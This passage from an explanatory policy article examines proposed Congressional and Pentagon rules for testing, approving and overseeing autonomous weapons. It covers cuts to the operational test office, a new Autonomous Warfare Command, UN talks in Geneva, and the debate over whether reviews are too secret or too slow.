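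According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the Senate bill would also require rules on testing and human oversight before prototyping, as well as before formal development and fielding. That would partly close the gap at the start of a project.

In its text, the House committee told the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but left the details to the department. The text would go further in one respect by extending the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, which quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute calling this a "big change". For a naval group, the directive could then cover the software that divides targets among the vehicles, even if that software runs on a ship or ashore.

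Liang links the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's policies. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying frontier AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". According to the report, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model in such a weapon. The directive gives suppliers no say in approval, but they may know of failures in their models that the reviewers need to hear about.

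The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The House Armed Services Committee released the final version on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). Both chambers still had to vote on it.

The final text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Its title on research and testing includes a section called "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels", which may come from the House proposal on drone boats that lose communications. None of the headings in that title mentions general rules for supervising autonomous weapons, ending their attacks or recording their decisions. Negotiators may have dropped the Senate's framework or placed it in another title.

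The same title contains a "test and evaluation repository". The House Armed Services Committee described its version as a list of test facilities that the services and their partners could use. This is different from the Senate's record of accidents.

### A smaller test office and a new command

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether the services have tested their weapons realistically. Under the directive, this office develops standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans of the largest programmes and any others it chooses to oversee, and evaluates the results. It has a seat on the working group but no vote in the senior review.

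Liang reports that the administration's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Hegseth had already ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 in May 2025. The Senate committee's rules would nonetheless make the same office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against an adapting enemy.

Autonomous groups are a poor place to cut outside testing, because the methods are new and the services want the vehicles quickly. An outside tester is the person most likely to question a test in which all 299 stop orders were given on one calm afternoon. Supporters of the cuts can argue that the services already run their own tests and that a second layer of staff slows things down, and they may be right about familiar equipment.

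The department is also creating a new command for these weapons, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo that calls for a nominee to lead it by 7 January and for the command to start operating by 1 October 2027, the day after the deadline for the Navy's first medium surface vessels. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but without legislation the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

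The Senate Armed Services Committee said its bill would permit a new combatant command focused on robot warfare. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that a four-star general would lead it. PolicyRisk adds that this commander would become the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems.

A command that uses the weapons will understand realistic conditions better than an office in Washington does. But its commander will want the weapons in service, and may have promised Congress a date. If the commander also decides whether the tests were good enough, an independent office must be able to see the original data and disagree in writing.

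The rewritten directive should also name the new command among the bodies that must submit autonomous weapons for approval. The 2023 version names Special Operations Command, which can develop and buy its own equipment, and the new command is seeking similar powers.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. This is largely why the November 2026 talks produced no mandate for a treaty.

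Many governments want to ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and limit the rest, for example by restricting their targets, duration and area of operation. The Congressional Research Service notes that a growing number of states and organisations want regulation or a ban. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus and could start treaty negotiations itself, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons might not take part.

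Compliance with a treaty would also be hard to check. A vehicle's autonomy may depend only on a software setting, which an inspector on the quay can't see and a crew can change after the inspector leaves. This weakens the case for a ban that relies on inspection, but not the case for common standards on testing and time limits, which governments could adopt for their own safety and describe to each other.

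The Cove quotes NATO's shared principles, which call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Each member decides who signs the approval and what evidence that person needs. Russia and China do not appear to have published a review process comparable to the American one.

### Too secret or too slow?

Critics complain that outsiders cannot tell whether the American review works. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any of them, and added that the policy exists so that the department can develop and field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs to. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* argued in October 2026 for putting safeguards into law. A law would at least be harder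 to change than a directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite on its own.

Officials have never presented the directive as a ban. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In a more recent reply, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department describes the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". That description is harder to defend, because the directive contains no such requirement and its senior reviews are for weapons that can attack without an operator in the loop.

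The opposite complaint is that reviews delay weapons that troops need. NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", and CSIS warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from combat. The argument is serious because delay can lead to sailors' deaths.

The public evidence that the senior review causes the delay is weak. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to speed up the Pentagon's historically lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot down drones. But many of those weapons would be exempt from the senior review, because they are semi-autonomous or defend crewed bases under supervision. Ordinary purchasing rules are a likelier cause of the delay.

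With the 2023 revision, the Pentagon also tried to make the process easier to use. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, partly because of a new flow chart and the working group, and Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. The Arms Control Association thought the changes were meant to help autonomous weapons win approval. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether they did, because it has not published how long reviews take. It could publish the number of reviews, refusals and waivers each year, and the average review time, without revealing how any weapon works.
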